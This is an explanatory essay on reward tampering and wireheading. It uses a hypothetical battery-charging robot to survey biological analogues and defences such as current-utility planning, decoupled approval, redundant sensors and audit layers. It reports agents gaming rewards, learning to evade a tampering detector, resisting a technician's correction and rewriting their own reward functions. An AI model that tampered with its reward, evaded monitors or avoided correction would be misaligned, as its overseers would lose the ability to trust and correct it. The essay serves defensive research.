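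Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal can also learn a taste's real value from later signals. These signals don't remove a substitute's appeal at the moment of choice, and they correct the animal only if they reach the brain through a channel that the substitute has not also falsified. In D'Agostino and colleagues' experiment, light imitated a signal that normally follows a meal and suppressed eating even in hungry mice offered chocolate.

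#### The body pushes back

Tolerance also limits interference, but mainly interference the body can predict. The animals' learned warming depended on a cue, so it would have protected them less against an alcohol injection given without that cue.

The way the body counteracts a disturbance can be dangerous, because it can encourage the behaviour that causes the disturbance. For example, if a person takes more of a drug to overcome tolerance, the body may adapt again.

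#### Several sensors watch the same need

The brain regulates thirst using separate sensors for the blood's concentration, volume and pressure, as *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* describes. An animal that fooled one sensor would still receive signals from the others. Leib and colleagues studied two brain regions that monitor the blood directly because they lie outside the barrier that shields most of the brain from it.

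The separate signals must still influence the same behaviour. Leib and colleagues suggest that they combine in the median preoptic nucleus, because mice pressed five to six times as often to stop stimulation there as to stop it in the two regions that feed into it. Silencing thirst neurons in that nucleus reduced drinking in thirsty mice, so an animal with several accurate sensors is still vulnerable to interference where their signals combine. A machine that averaged several gauges into one stored number would have the same weakness.

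The signal divides again beyond that point. Leib and colleagues stimulated three of the pathways that leave the nucleus, and each made mice drink. Only two were unpleasant, and mice did not press a lever to stop any of the three. An animal that silenced one unpleasant pathway might still have a reason to drink, although the researchers did not test this.

#### Thought cannot rewrite the loop

People cannot decide to stop being thirsty the way the battery robot might overwrite its gauge. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* observes that people rarely fight the loops behind drives like thirst directly and usually work around them. It attributes these loops largely to the hypothalamus and notes that insects have similar ones without a cortex, the part of the mammalian brain most involved in planning. An animal can therefore plan how to find water without being able to change the signal that makes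 it search.

Yoshida and colleagues add that an animal usually has to obtain a resource from outside its body to meet a need, which makes movement part of regulation. A mouse has to find water before it can drink, but a robot with write access to its gauge can change the reading without moving.

People can't easily tamper with their own regulation because they lack direct access to the hypothalamus, though they have found ways around this with drugs and surgery. They can also satiate themselves artificially without such access, for example by drinking something sweetened with saccharin.

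#### Small errors hurt before large ones

An animal cannot learn that a fatal temperature is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could raise or lower its internal state by one unit at a time, starting 30 units from its set-point with no knowledge of what was dangerous. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment and made the agent less likely to repeat it. Over a million steps, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set-point. Among 100,000 such agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units.

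This protection depends on the agent sensing each small error. If it silenced the sensor at 30 units, the next step away would bring no punishment, so the reward would not stop it from continuing. Falsifying the sensor therefore hides the present shortage and removes the warnings that would keep it from becoming fatal.

### What evolved bodies can show about machines

Unlike Metoyer's agents, these mice have needs that are separate from the signals for them, so experiments can show which of the two their behaviour follows. When researchers changed the signal while the shortage remained, the animals' behaviour followed the signal. Hungry mice even sought out a false sign of fullness. A machine would not have to be intelligent to do the same, provided that it could learn from reward and had a way to change the reading.

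We can learn much less about machines from how often animals tamper. A mouse's skull and the layout of its nervous system prevent it from reaching its own thirst neurons, and Allen and colleagues needed genetic engineering, surgery and a laser to reach them. A robot may need only one command to tamper with itself. A designer could also deny it that command, which would make the robot harder to corrupt than an animal that likes saccharin.

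Evolution's protections also reflect the dangers that animals met in the past. An animal that ignored starvation because a leaf tasted sweet would have left few descendants, but animals did not encounter refined cocaine or electrodes as they evolved. A designer who copied a biological safeguard would copy its gaps too, and a robot might face different dangers, such as software that can rewrite its memory.

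Bodies also lack a designer whose intentions could settle what counts as a fault. If the battery robot hid its own shortage, its owner could call that a fault by pointing to what the gauge was for. D'Agostino and colleagues think that a pathway that relieves hunger could help people lose weight, because the discomfort of hunger makes diets hard to follow. The false signal would then serve a goal that the person had chosen.

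The battery robot's figures have no measured counterpart in animals. Keramati and Gutkin propose drive reduction as a hypothesis about the brain and describe a test that could distinguish their version from a simpler one. If they are right, a slightly hungry animal should find a large meal less rewarding than a moderate one, and a very large meal could even be unpleasant, because it would overshoot the set-point. In the simpler version, reward keeps rising with meal size. Preference tests show that hungry mice value a false signal of fullness, but not whether its total value has a cap, as it would under a drive-reduction reward.

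## Protections that change what the agent is rewarded for

The battery robot tampers because its software rewards any fall in the computed drive, however the robot causes it. A designer can try to remove this motive by changing the reward rule, even if the robot can still alter its gauge and set-point. Researchers developed most such rules for reinforcement learning in general, so the battery robot serves here as an illustration.

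### Judging plans by the present set-point

A robot that lowers its set-point from 1.0 to 0.4 gains reward because its software scores the result against the new target. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Before acting, the agent simulates possible futures and uses its current reward function to score them all, including those in which that function has changed.

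Suppose the robot has a charge of 0.4 and is three steps from the dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, recharging is worth 0.262. Lowering the set-point is worth nothing, because the robot measures the gap against its present target, and that gap is still 0.6. Under this rule, the robot also gains nothing from a cycle of moving the set-point back and forth, because against a single target, running the battery down loses what recharging gained. But the protection works only if the robot plans this way. A robot that learned by trial and error from the rewards it received could still learn the cycle.

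Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the rule. A foreseeing agent predicts that a changed reward function will change its own later behaviour. An ignoring agent plans as if it will always pursue its present goal. In one of their grid worlds, the reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The foreseeing agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

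The same thing can happen when a designer has a good reason to change a set-point. Suppose a technician is waiting on the direct route to the dock to lower the robot's set-point to 0.8, so that the battery lasts longer. The foreseeing robot predicts that it will then charge only to 0.8. By its present standard, that leaves a drive of 0.04 and reduces the value of the trip from 0.262 to 0.233. If avoiding the technician takes one extra step, the trip is worth 0.236, so the robot takes the detour. With two extra steps, the trip would be worth only 0.213, and the robot would take the direct route. The ignoring robot expects 0.262 from the direct route, so it walks past the technician and accepts the change.

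| Situation | Foreseeing robot | Ignoring robot |
|---|---|---|
| It could lower its own set-point | Leaves it alone | Has no reason to lower it |
| A technician wants to change the set-point | Resists if resisting is cheap | Accepts |
| A software fault is about to corrupt the set-point | Tries to prevent it | Does nothing to prevent it |

The choice therefore depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents or about a robot that resists correction. Some standard algorithms may already take one of these approaches. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, may ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, may take them into account.

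A mathematical argument about incentives supports both versions. It assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A charging station that gave priority to robots with high set-points would break this assumption, because a robot could then gain power by raising its set-point.

### Why a ban on changing set-points is costly

The simplest defence against set-point shifts is to fix every set-point permanently, but this also rules out allostasis. Lee and colleagues point out that animals act flexibly as their goals change, whereas robots need further instructions from a designer. Robots with fixed set-points would still need those instructions.

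Planning ahead can make up for a fixed set-point. Suppose a robot's charge and set-point are both 0.8, and it is about to cross a corridor that uses 0.5 of its charge. If it first charges to 1.0, it loses 0.04 in reward for overshooting and then a discounted 0.045 for the crossing, or 0.085 in total. If it waits a step and leaves with 0.8, it loses 0.225. So if the robot knows about the crossing, it will charge above its set-point without anyone having to raise the set-point.

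Often only the designer knows what the robot will need. If a scheduling program raises the set-point because tomorrow's route is longer, the robot gets information it could not have predicted. With a fixed set-point, it would leave with too little charge. However, a set-point that carries such information violates another of Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, which the foreseeing version needs. A foreseeing robot might interfere with its set-point to see how the designer reacts, since the reaction could reveal what is coming. The ignoring version does not need this assumption, but it does not prepare for changes it could have predicted.

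Everitt and colleagues also analyse rules that let an agent anticipate changes to its reward function without being able to influence them. One rule uses the reward function the agent would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The battery robot could aim for the set-point the scheduler would have chosen if the robot had stayed at the dock. A longer route tomorrow would still raise this target, but the robot's own shortage of charge could not lower it. However, the robot may ignore a justified change. If a technician lowered the set-point because the robot had damaged a cell on a trip, the robot would disregard the change, since the damage would not have happened at the dock.

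Under another rule, the agent treats the designer's instructions as evidence about the intended set-point. The designer then has to specify how likely each instruction would be for each set-point they might intend, because the agent cannot learn this from data. Both rules give the agent a motive to seek more information about its goal. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it could extend to forcefully interrogating the user.

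### Basing reward on history or belief

Fixing the set-point does not stop an agent from falsifying its gauge reading. One response is to compute the reward from the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The battery robot's software could reward a rise in the gauge reading from 0.4 to 1.0 only if the log showed a trip to the dock and a gradual increase in charge. It would give no reward for a sudden jump after the robot wrote to the gauge's memory.

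Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward that policy and nothing else. This result is of little help in practice, because a designer who could specify the right policy that exactly could program it into the robot directly. A useful function has to reward many genuine ways of recharging while rejecting every false one, and the proof gives no method for writing one.

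Another proposal, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's belief about the true state. The battery robot might estimate its charge from the gauge, the current its motors draw and the time since it last docked. If it considers overwriting the gauge to read 1.0, it predicts that it will still believe the charge is 0.4, because it will know what it did. It therefore expects no extra reward from the false reading.

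#### How a belief can go wrong

A belief can be false even if the agent never edits it. Suppose the robot's gauge jumps to 1.0 and the robot has no record of why. It thinks a faulty gauge would show such a jump half the time and a sound gauge 1% of the time, perhaps because someone swapped the battery. If it was 95% sure beforehand that the gauge was sound, it should now put the chance of a fault at about 72%. If it was 99.9% sure, it should put the chance at about 5% and would probably believe the reading.

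The agent might also change the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that an ignoring agent has no incentive to do this if it evaluates its plans with its current model, whereas a foreseeing agent may try to preserve that model. Ordinary retraining is also a risk, because the new model may store beliefs differently. For example, the old model might store 90% confidence that the battery is full as (0.9, 0.1), and the new one might store it as (0.1, 0.9). Reward software that still read the first number would then reward the robot for believing its battery was empty.

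The software must also interpret beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal the true state. If all information about the charge came through the same false gauge, the belief would add no protection.

### A test of the idea in learning agents

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned judgement by present values into a training method. The agent first learns from data that contains no tampering, which gives it a model of reward and an estimate of future value. When a later experience brings a surprising reward, the method does the following:

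1. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it.
2. It scores both copies with the agent's present estimates.
3. It discards the experience if including it leads to a lower score.

The battery robot could first learn to use the dock while it had no access to its gauge. If it later overwrote the gauge and received a reward of 0.36, its reward model would have predicted no reward. The copy trained on this experience would overwrite the gauge more often and recharge less. It would therefore score lower under the robot's current estimates, and the robot would discard the experience.

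Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Two of the robot tasks included sensor faults that gave false bonuses, such as a motion sensor that failed when a walking robot hit the ground hard at speed. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the loopholes. Agents trained with the new method performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

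In the tomato-watering world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real plants. For the battery robot, this would mean a model that predicts the actual charge, as in the proposal to reward beliefs.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates of total reward are always within ε of the true value, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true total by more than 2ε. But the estimates are not guaranteed to be that accurate, and the researchers warn that poor initial values can become entrenched. For the same reason, a robot that had learned to charge to 1.0 might discard the experiences that would teach it a legitimate new set-point of 0.8.

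A simpler method, freezing the learned reward model, did nearly as well in many cases. Its agents matched those trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter start with an agent that doesn't know its true goal. The agent considers several possible utility functions (rules that assign a value to each state of the world) and uses the rewards it observes to work out which is right.

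Suppose the battery robot is unsure of its proper set-point. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a set-point of 1.0 and 1/3 to 0.4, and it values each state at minus the squared gap between its charge and the set-point. Staying at a charge of 0.4 is worth −0.24 on average and charging to 1.0 is worth −0.12, so a robot that doesn't tamper recharges.

If the robot can overwrite the reward it observes, it can stay at a charge of 0.4 and set the observed reward to 0. At that charge, only a target of 0.4 would produce a reward of 0, so the robot concludes that its target is 0.4 and that it needs nothing. It has shifted its own set-point by creating false evidence. This plan is worth 0, which is better than −0.12. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

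For every state that an action might lead to, their restriction compares the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe, including any effect of tampering, with the prediction implied by its present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions match. At a charge of 0.4, the robot's beliefs imply a 1/3 chance of a reward of 0 and a 2/3 chance of −0.36. Overwriting makes a reward of 0 certain, so the restriction forbids it and the robot recharges. The robot can still learn from rewards, because the restriction applies only to what it expects before it acts.

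Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent has no incentive to wirehead, and the designer does not have to list which actions count as tampering. They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions with one of four reward-sensor settings. An ordinary agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. For most parameter values, the rule limited the restricted agent to states with an accurate sensor.

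The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, two states known to have an accurate sensor were enough to set up this agreement. A designer could try this with the battery robot by manually measuring its charge at a few levels, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how well an approximate match would work.

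#### Evidence can mislead an honest learner

The proof also assumes that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The forum post *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. It concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent infers what a person wants from the person's actions. Some people had argued that such an agent would not wirehead, because it uses observations only as evidence.

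The example has a good state, where observations are accurate, and a faulty state, where they aren't. In the faulty state, the supervisor tries to move the agent to the good state, but the agent sees the supervisor choose the opposite action. It concludes that the supervisor prefers the faulty state and stays there. The supervisor's choices in the good state can't correct this mistake, because none of them leads to the faulty state. The battery robot could similarly misread a technician's signals in one corner of a building and conclude that it should wait there instead of charging.

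tom4everitt suggests that requiring several sources of evidence may help somewhat, but notes that a group of faulty states that agree with each other would cause the same problem. In a comment, Stuart Armstrong argues that a person who acts against their own preferences would make a better example than a sensor error. Either way, the agent has done nothing that a restriction on deliberate tampering would forbid.

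### Asking about actions the agent does not take

When an agent is scored on an action after taking it, the action can corrupt the score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action taken from the action scored. At each step, the agent's policy independently produces two actions. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about. The approval already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent does not have to add up future scores.

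Suppose the battery robot is equally likely to go to the dock, which deserves a score of 1, or overwrite its feedback, which deserves 0. Overwriting adds 10 to whatever score arrives on that step. In ordinary training, the dock scores 1 and overwriting scores 10, so the robot learns to overwrite. With separate questions, the robot asks for feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so it overwrites half of the scores whichever action it asks about. This adds 5 on average to both scores, so the dock averages 6 and overwriting averages 5, which preserves the dock's advantage of 1.

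Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering leaves the average policy update unchanged if it adds the same amount to the score for every question. They consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, and a false gauge could easily break it. A supervisor that relied on a reading of 1.0 would see no reason to approve a trip to the dock but might still approve other work. The supervisor therefore needs its own measurement of the charge.

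The experiments used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. The agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks stores its feedback. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, and moving the other corrupts all later feedback. The table shows results for a task with small apples and one large apple behind a locked door.

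| How the agent learns | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it cannot influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents sometimes disturb the blocks by accident, since the agent in that row had nothing to gain from moving them. The results are averages over two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which would be a more reliable supervisor than most people.

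#### Looking only one step ahead

In the same experiment, approval alone removed most of the tampering. Agents that received approval for their own actions still corrupted the blocks they happened to pass, but did not seek them out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a training method that rewards each action immediately and leaves the planning to a supervisor's judgement.

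One test of MONA uses a camera to watch a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the task ends when the camera sees it. An agent that plans several steps ahead learns to block the camera with one box so that it can score with both. An agent trained with MONA pushes in only one. Reward hacking returns in a separate loan-application task when approval depends on the results of actions instead of the supervisor's prediction.

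Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method does not prevent single-step tampering. It might stop the battery robot from crossing a room to fetch a charged cell and hold it against its gauge. But if the robot still received an immediate reward for any fall in its computed drive, the method would not discourage it from overwriting the gauge, which would earn 0.36 in a single step.

#### Keeping self-assessments out of the reward

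The language models in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* inflated the grades they gave themselves most when those grades set their reward. Likewise, the battery robot's own report of its charge should not determine its reward. The reward could instead be based on the dock's measurement of the energy it delivers.

Rewards based on belief need not conflict with this rule, even though a belief about charge is also a self-assessment, as long as reward doesn't train the belief itself. Under Hibbard's proposal, the agent learns its beliefs by predicting observations and uses them to judge plans, whereas in the language-model experiment, reward trained the grades directly. If a designer let reward adjust the robot's estimate of its charge, that estimate could become inflated as the grades did.

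Africa and Ting conclude that designers will probably also have to verify that models cannot influence the observations used to evaluate them. A delivery meter at the dock would not help if the robot could reset it.

### Charging a price for tampering

A designer can leave the reward rule as it is and subtract a penalty for tampering. In Metoyer's experiment, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for every agent to learn the task, but Metoyer knew which action to penalise. In most other systems, the designer first needs a detector for tampering.

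The penalty has to be larger when the detector is less reliable. Falsifying the gauge immediately earns the battery robot 0.098 more reward than the trip to the dock, so the average penalty per attempt has to exceed that amount. A penalty of 1 is enough if the detector catches more than about 10% of attempts. If the robot finds a method that the detector catches only 2% of the time, the penalty has to be about 5. With a penalty that large, the robot also loses a lot of reward when there is a false alarm, for example when a technician swaps the battery and the reading jumps.

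Uesato and colleagues tried this approach with a neural network trained on examples of tampering. The network detected every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalised a new agent according to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that estimate passed 50%. The agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%.

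Opryshko and colleagues also found that penalties worked less well than discarding suspicious experiences. The penalties discouraged the simulated copies from tampering too, which made it harder for the method to detect where an experience would lead.

Corrective training besides penalties can also fail to eliminate tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions. This happened in less than 1% of attempts in new environments, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training the models to be harmless stopped it completely.

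Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a rule such as decoupled approval, so that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector plays no part in training, the agent gets no reward for learning to evade it.

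## Protections that keep the agent away from its sensors and set-points

A changed reward rule can fail to prevent tampering if the robot learns by trial and error or if its estimates are wrong. A designer can also make tampering harder by controlling who and what can access the gauge, the set-point and the software that connects them.

### Separating regulation from learning

In the simplest design, a small fixed circuit stores the set-point, reads the gauge, computes the drive and sends out the reward. The learning component can read these values but not change them. This stops the battery robot from overwriting its gauge or lowering its set-point. The robot can still recharge at the dock or hold a charged cell against the gauge.

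The barrier has to let readings through in one direction, to the learning component, because otherwise they could not guide the robot to the dock. Candia-Rivera recommends keeping the monitoring of internal variables separate from the policy, so that the signals are less likely to become targets themselves.

Brains have a similar division. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the cortex as a machine that learns much of its ability from experience. It contrasts this with a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which follows relatively static rules laid down by evolution. The steering subsystem has some plasticity, so the comparison is a better argument for a regulator that is hard to change than for one that can never change.

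*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* compares the hypothalamus's loops to PID controllers, simple engineering devices that correct a variable based on its current error, its accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The post describes it as puzzling that such simple loops can redirect a large learning system so quickly. A policy trained on one reward normally needs retraining when the reward changes, but a sated animal immediately loses interest in food.

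The post's proposed answer would also help a designer who wants to keep the set-point out of the learning component. The agent learns a separate prediction of future reward for each of several basic rewards. As long as its policy stays the same, the prediction for any weighted mixture of those rewards is the same mixture of the predictions. The battery robot's squared-gap reward happens to split up in this way. For a set-point s,

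reward = 2s × (change in charge) − (change in squared charge)

A recharge from 0.4 to 1.0 raises the charge by 0.6 and its square by 0.84. The reward is 0.36 with a set-point of 1.0 and 0.12 with a set-point of 0.8. If the learning component predicts the two changes, the fixed circuit can combine them using whatever set-point it holds, so the robot responds to a new set-point without retraining. Its choices may not be the best at first, because the predictions assume it will keep following its old policy.

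A commenter on the post objects to a related proposal to blend whole policies. A driver at a junction may want to turn left or right, but blending the two would steer the car straight ahead. The post describes the evidence for large systems as speculative.

#### Ways round the barrier

The fixed circuit responds to whatever its gauge reads, so a robot that cannot write to the gauge can still change what the gauge measures. The barrier may also have a gap that the designer overlooked. In software, the barrier often consists of permission settings, and some of OpenAI's agents altered the settings of their own evaluations.

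The robot might also work through someone who has access. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on Everitt and colleagues' analysis to argue that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of an environment it can shape. If the robot reports that its gauge reads too low and a technician recalibrates it so that a charge of 0.4 reads as 1.0, the robot earns 0.36 without touching anything itself.

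The reward rule affects which requests the robot has reason to make. If the robot judges plans by its present set-point, it gains nothing by asking for a lower one. It still gains by asking for a false recalibration if it judges plans by what the gauge will read. Basing reward on the robot's belief about the true charge would remove that motive too, as long as the belief stayed accurate.

### Redundant sensors

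A designer can fit several sensors, so that falsifying one is not enough. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many falsified sensors a system can tolerate. They had industrial plants in mind, such as the Australian sewage network from which a hacker released a million litres of sewage in 2000.

They describe a system with n internal variables and p sensors by two equations:

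next state = A × state

readings = C × state + errors

The matrix A describes how the variables change from one step to the next, and C describes how each sensor responds to them. An attacker controls up to q sensors and can add an error of any size to their readings. The theorem concerns whether someone can always recover the true state under these conditions:

- The system is linear, and the person recovering the state knows A and C exactly.
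- Any control inputs, such as charging current, are also known.
- The other sensors are free of noise.
- The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, although nobody else knows which ones.

Recovery is possible exactly when any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation. Suppose that one sensor may be false (q = 1) and that only two sensors can tell a given pair of states apart. If one of them indicates the first state and the other indicates the second, either could be false, and the remaining sensors cannot show which.

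Since there are only p sensors, the number of false ones, q, must be less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this limit after n steps of readings, and that taking more readings does not raise it. A system with three sensors can therefore tolerate one false sensor, and a system with five can tolerate two.

"Almost all" here means that a random choice of A and C would practically never produce an exception, but engineers do not choose sensors at random. Suppose the battery robot has three charge gauges and two thermometers, and its charge and temperature do not affect each other. It cannot tolerate even one false thermometer, because only two of its five sensors respond to temperature. If heat drains the battery at a known rate, the charge gauges' readings over time also carry information about temperature, and the robot can tolerate any one false sensor. It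 can tolerate two only if charge also affects temperature.

#### Three charge gauges

With three gauges that measure charge directly, the software can look for the charge value that would make the fewest gauges false. This search becomes impractical in large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors but may tolerate fewer false sensors. For three identical gauges, the faster method takes the median reading.

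The table shows how the robot's reward depends on the way the software combines the readings, when the true charge is 0.4 and the set-point is 1.0.

| Readings | Mean | Reward using the mean | Median | Reward using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

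Averaging gives poor protection because, if the software accepts readings above 1, the robot can earn the whole 0.36 by falsifying a single gauge. With the median, the robot gains nothing by falsifying one gauge but earns the full reward by falsifying two. With only two gauges, the software could detect a disagreement but not identify the false one.

The limit applies to whatever the robot can corrupt separately. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an apparent attack on a sensor may be an attack on the link that carries its reading. If three gauges write to one stored number, the robot can falsify all three readings by changing that number. Their results also imply that a better charging rule cannot compensate for too few accurate gauges, because any rule that stabilises such a system despite false sensors can also be used to recover the system's state.

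Real gauges never agree exactly, so they do not meet the theorem's no-noise condition. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses sensor attacks with noise. Because of noise, the battery robot's software must allow some disagreement between gauges, and a small falsification can fit within that allowance.

### Checking readings against physics

Fawzi and colleagues describe an older approach from fault detection, which compares a sensor's measurements with a model of the system. The difference between the two is called the residual. For a battery, the model can be a simple tally of the energy going in and out.

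Suppose the robot's battery holds 100 watt-hours and its gauge jumps from 0.4 to 1.0 while the dock supplies nothing and the motors use 2 watt-hours. The account predicts a charge of 0.38, so the residual is 0.62. Software that accepts residuals up to 0.05 would reject the reading and withhold the reward.

This check works against the charged cell, which defeats the other protections. Three voltage gauges on the same contacts would all measure the cell and read 1.0, but the energy account would show that no energy had entered the battery. The check would also detect a robot claiming credit for touching a dead dock. It would not detect a set-point shift, because the gauge remains accurate.

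The robot can try to keep its false changes within the tolerance. If the software checks only the change at each step, a robot that inflates its reading by 0.001 per step can hide a shortage of 0.6 after 600 steps. A running total would catch this, but measurement errors also build up in the total. If the energy meter can be wrong by 2%, the total may be off by 10 watt-hours, or 0.1 of a full charge, after 500 watt-hours have passed through the battery. The robot could hide a shortage of that size until someone tested the battery independently.

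Fawzi and colleagues note that fault detection usually needs a separate residual for each way a system can fail, and that an attacker can create too many combinations to list. A deliberate falsifier can also look for a failure the designer did not include. If the robot loses reward when it fails the check, training may teach it to find such a failure, much as Uesato and colleagues' agents learned to move blocks without alerting a detector.

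If an agent's needs are only numbers in memory, its software can check them against a record of events, since there is no energy to measure. In Metoyer's task, the grasp need should fall only when the agent picks something up, and the open need only when the door changes. If both drop to zero without either event, the software can restore the old values. The agent must not be able to edit the record, or it could add the missing events.

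### When the robot maintains its own sensors

The recovery theorem limits how many sensors can be false, but does not cover how hard they are to falsify. Three gauges protect against accidental faults much better than one. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. But a robot that learns to falsify one gauge has probably learned to falsify the other two, especially if all three are identical and side by side.

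Fawzi and colleagues assume that the same sensors stay false, because an attacker usually needs much longer to seize a sensor than the software needs to estimate the state. But a robot that cleans, recalibrates and replaces its own gauges already has access to all of them, so it could falsify different gauges at different moments. The median would still give the right charge if only one gauge were false at a time, but a system that needs several steps of readings to work out its state would lose the theorem's guarantee.

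The software also relies on some information that the robot supplies. For example, an energy account uses a record of the current drawn by the motors, which the robot may be able to alter. Fawzi and colleagues extend some of their results to attacks on actuators, the parts that carry out commands, but those results still assume a limit on how many parts the attacker controls. Recalibration is a different problem because it changes how a sensor responds to the state, and the theorem requires that response to be known exactly.

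Even maintenance that looks legitimate can remove the protection. If the robot reports that an accurate gauge is faulty and a technician disconnects it, only two gauges remain, and the software can no longer correct a single false reading.

A designer can have someone other than the robot maintain most of the gauges. At least two of three gauges, or three of five, have to stay out of the robot's reach. The gauges should also work on different principles, so that a charged cell or a faulty update cannot falsify all their readings.

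### Who may change a set-point

Accurate sensors do not help if the robot can switch to an easier set-point. Permanently banning set-point changes would also block useful ones, so a designer needs rules for who may change a set-point, how far and how often. Candia-Rivera proposes that mechanisms for adjusting an agent's goals should operate within predefined boundaries, with fail-safe policies and regular audits to detect reward hacking.

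#### Range and frequency

Suppose the battery robot may choose any set-point from 0.7 to 1.0. At a charge of 0.4, it can gain 0.27 by lowering the set-point to 0.7, if changing the set-point counts toward the reward. That is three quarters of what it would gain if it could lower the set-point to 0.4. A minimum of 0.9 would reduce the gain to 0.11. The range limits the damage more than it reduces the incentive, because a robot with a set-point of 0.7 still has a reason to charge to that level.

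A limited range also reduces the reward from moving the set-point back and forth when the moves are exempt. The robot gains 0.18 per cycle between 0.7 and 1.0, compared with 0.72 between 0.4 and 1.0. Because the cycle still produces reward, the designer should limit how often the set-point can move. With one change allowed per day, the robot could gain at most about 0.09 a day this way.

If the stored value falls outside the range or becomes unreadable, a fail-safe policy could restore a default of 1.0 and send the robot to the dock. Defaults can also be too cautious. Candia-Rivera warns that strong internal drives may lead an agent to refuse harmless tasks or end demanding ones early, so whoever sets the range must consider the robot's users as well as its battery.

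#### Authority and records

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes a fuller set of controls for agents with persistent drives. In this design, an adaptive component called the id influences whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. A reasoning model, such as a language model, works out how to do it. Two further layers stay outside both:

- An authorisation layer decides which attempted actions may go ahead.
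- An attribution layer records whose authority, which agent and which tool lay behind each action.

The drive can therefore change what the agent attempts, but not what it has permission to do. Shkolnikov also says that the id must not be able to expand its own permissions, change the recorded origin of the signals that shape it, or erase the record of its actions. Authentication and isolation should protect the channels that carry those signals, and the system should distinguish a trusted outcome from a claim about one. For the battery robot, a reading from the dock's own energy meter would count as a trusted outcome, while the robot's report that it had recharged would be a claim.

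Under such a scheme, the authorisation layer would check who asked to lower the set-point and whether the new value is within the permitted range. The record would include the battery's charge at the time and the reason given. An auditor could then check whether set-points fall whenever the battery is low, which would suggest tampering, or follow the next day's route, which would suggest planning.

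The limits on permissions and records restrain the drive itself, while the protections for the signal channels mainly guard against outsiders who corrupt an agent's observations or memory. The paper cites research on reward tampering, in which the agent itself interferes, and leaves open whether that analysis applies to drives that develop through survival instead of reward. Access controls could restrict both kinds of interference, but an agent that works inside the system all day has more opportunities than an outsider to find a gap in them.

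### How fixing one kind of change can worsen another

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that protecting an agent's goals involves a trade-off. They distinguish four ways its effective goals can change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example for a self-regulating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning gives the agent new goals | It comes to value sitting at the dock for its own sake |
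| Representation drift | Learning changes how it interprets a goal | Its estimate of "motor strain" comes to measure something else |
| Motivation hacking | The agent edits its motivation system | It lowers its set-point |
| Representation hacking | The agent makes its goals seem fulfilled | It holds a charged cell against the gauge |

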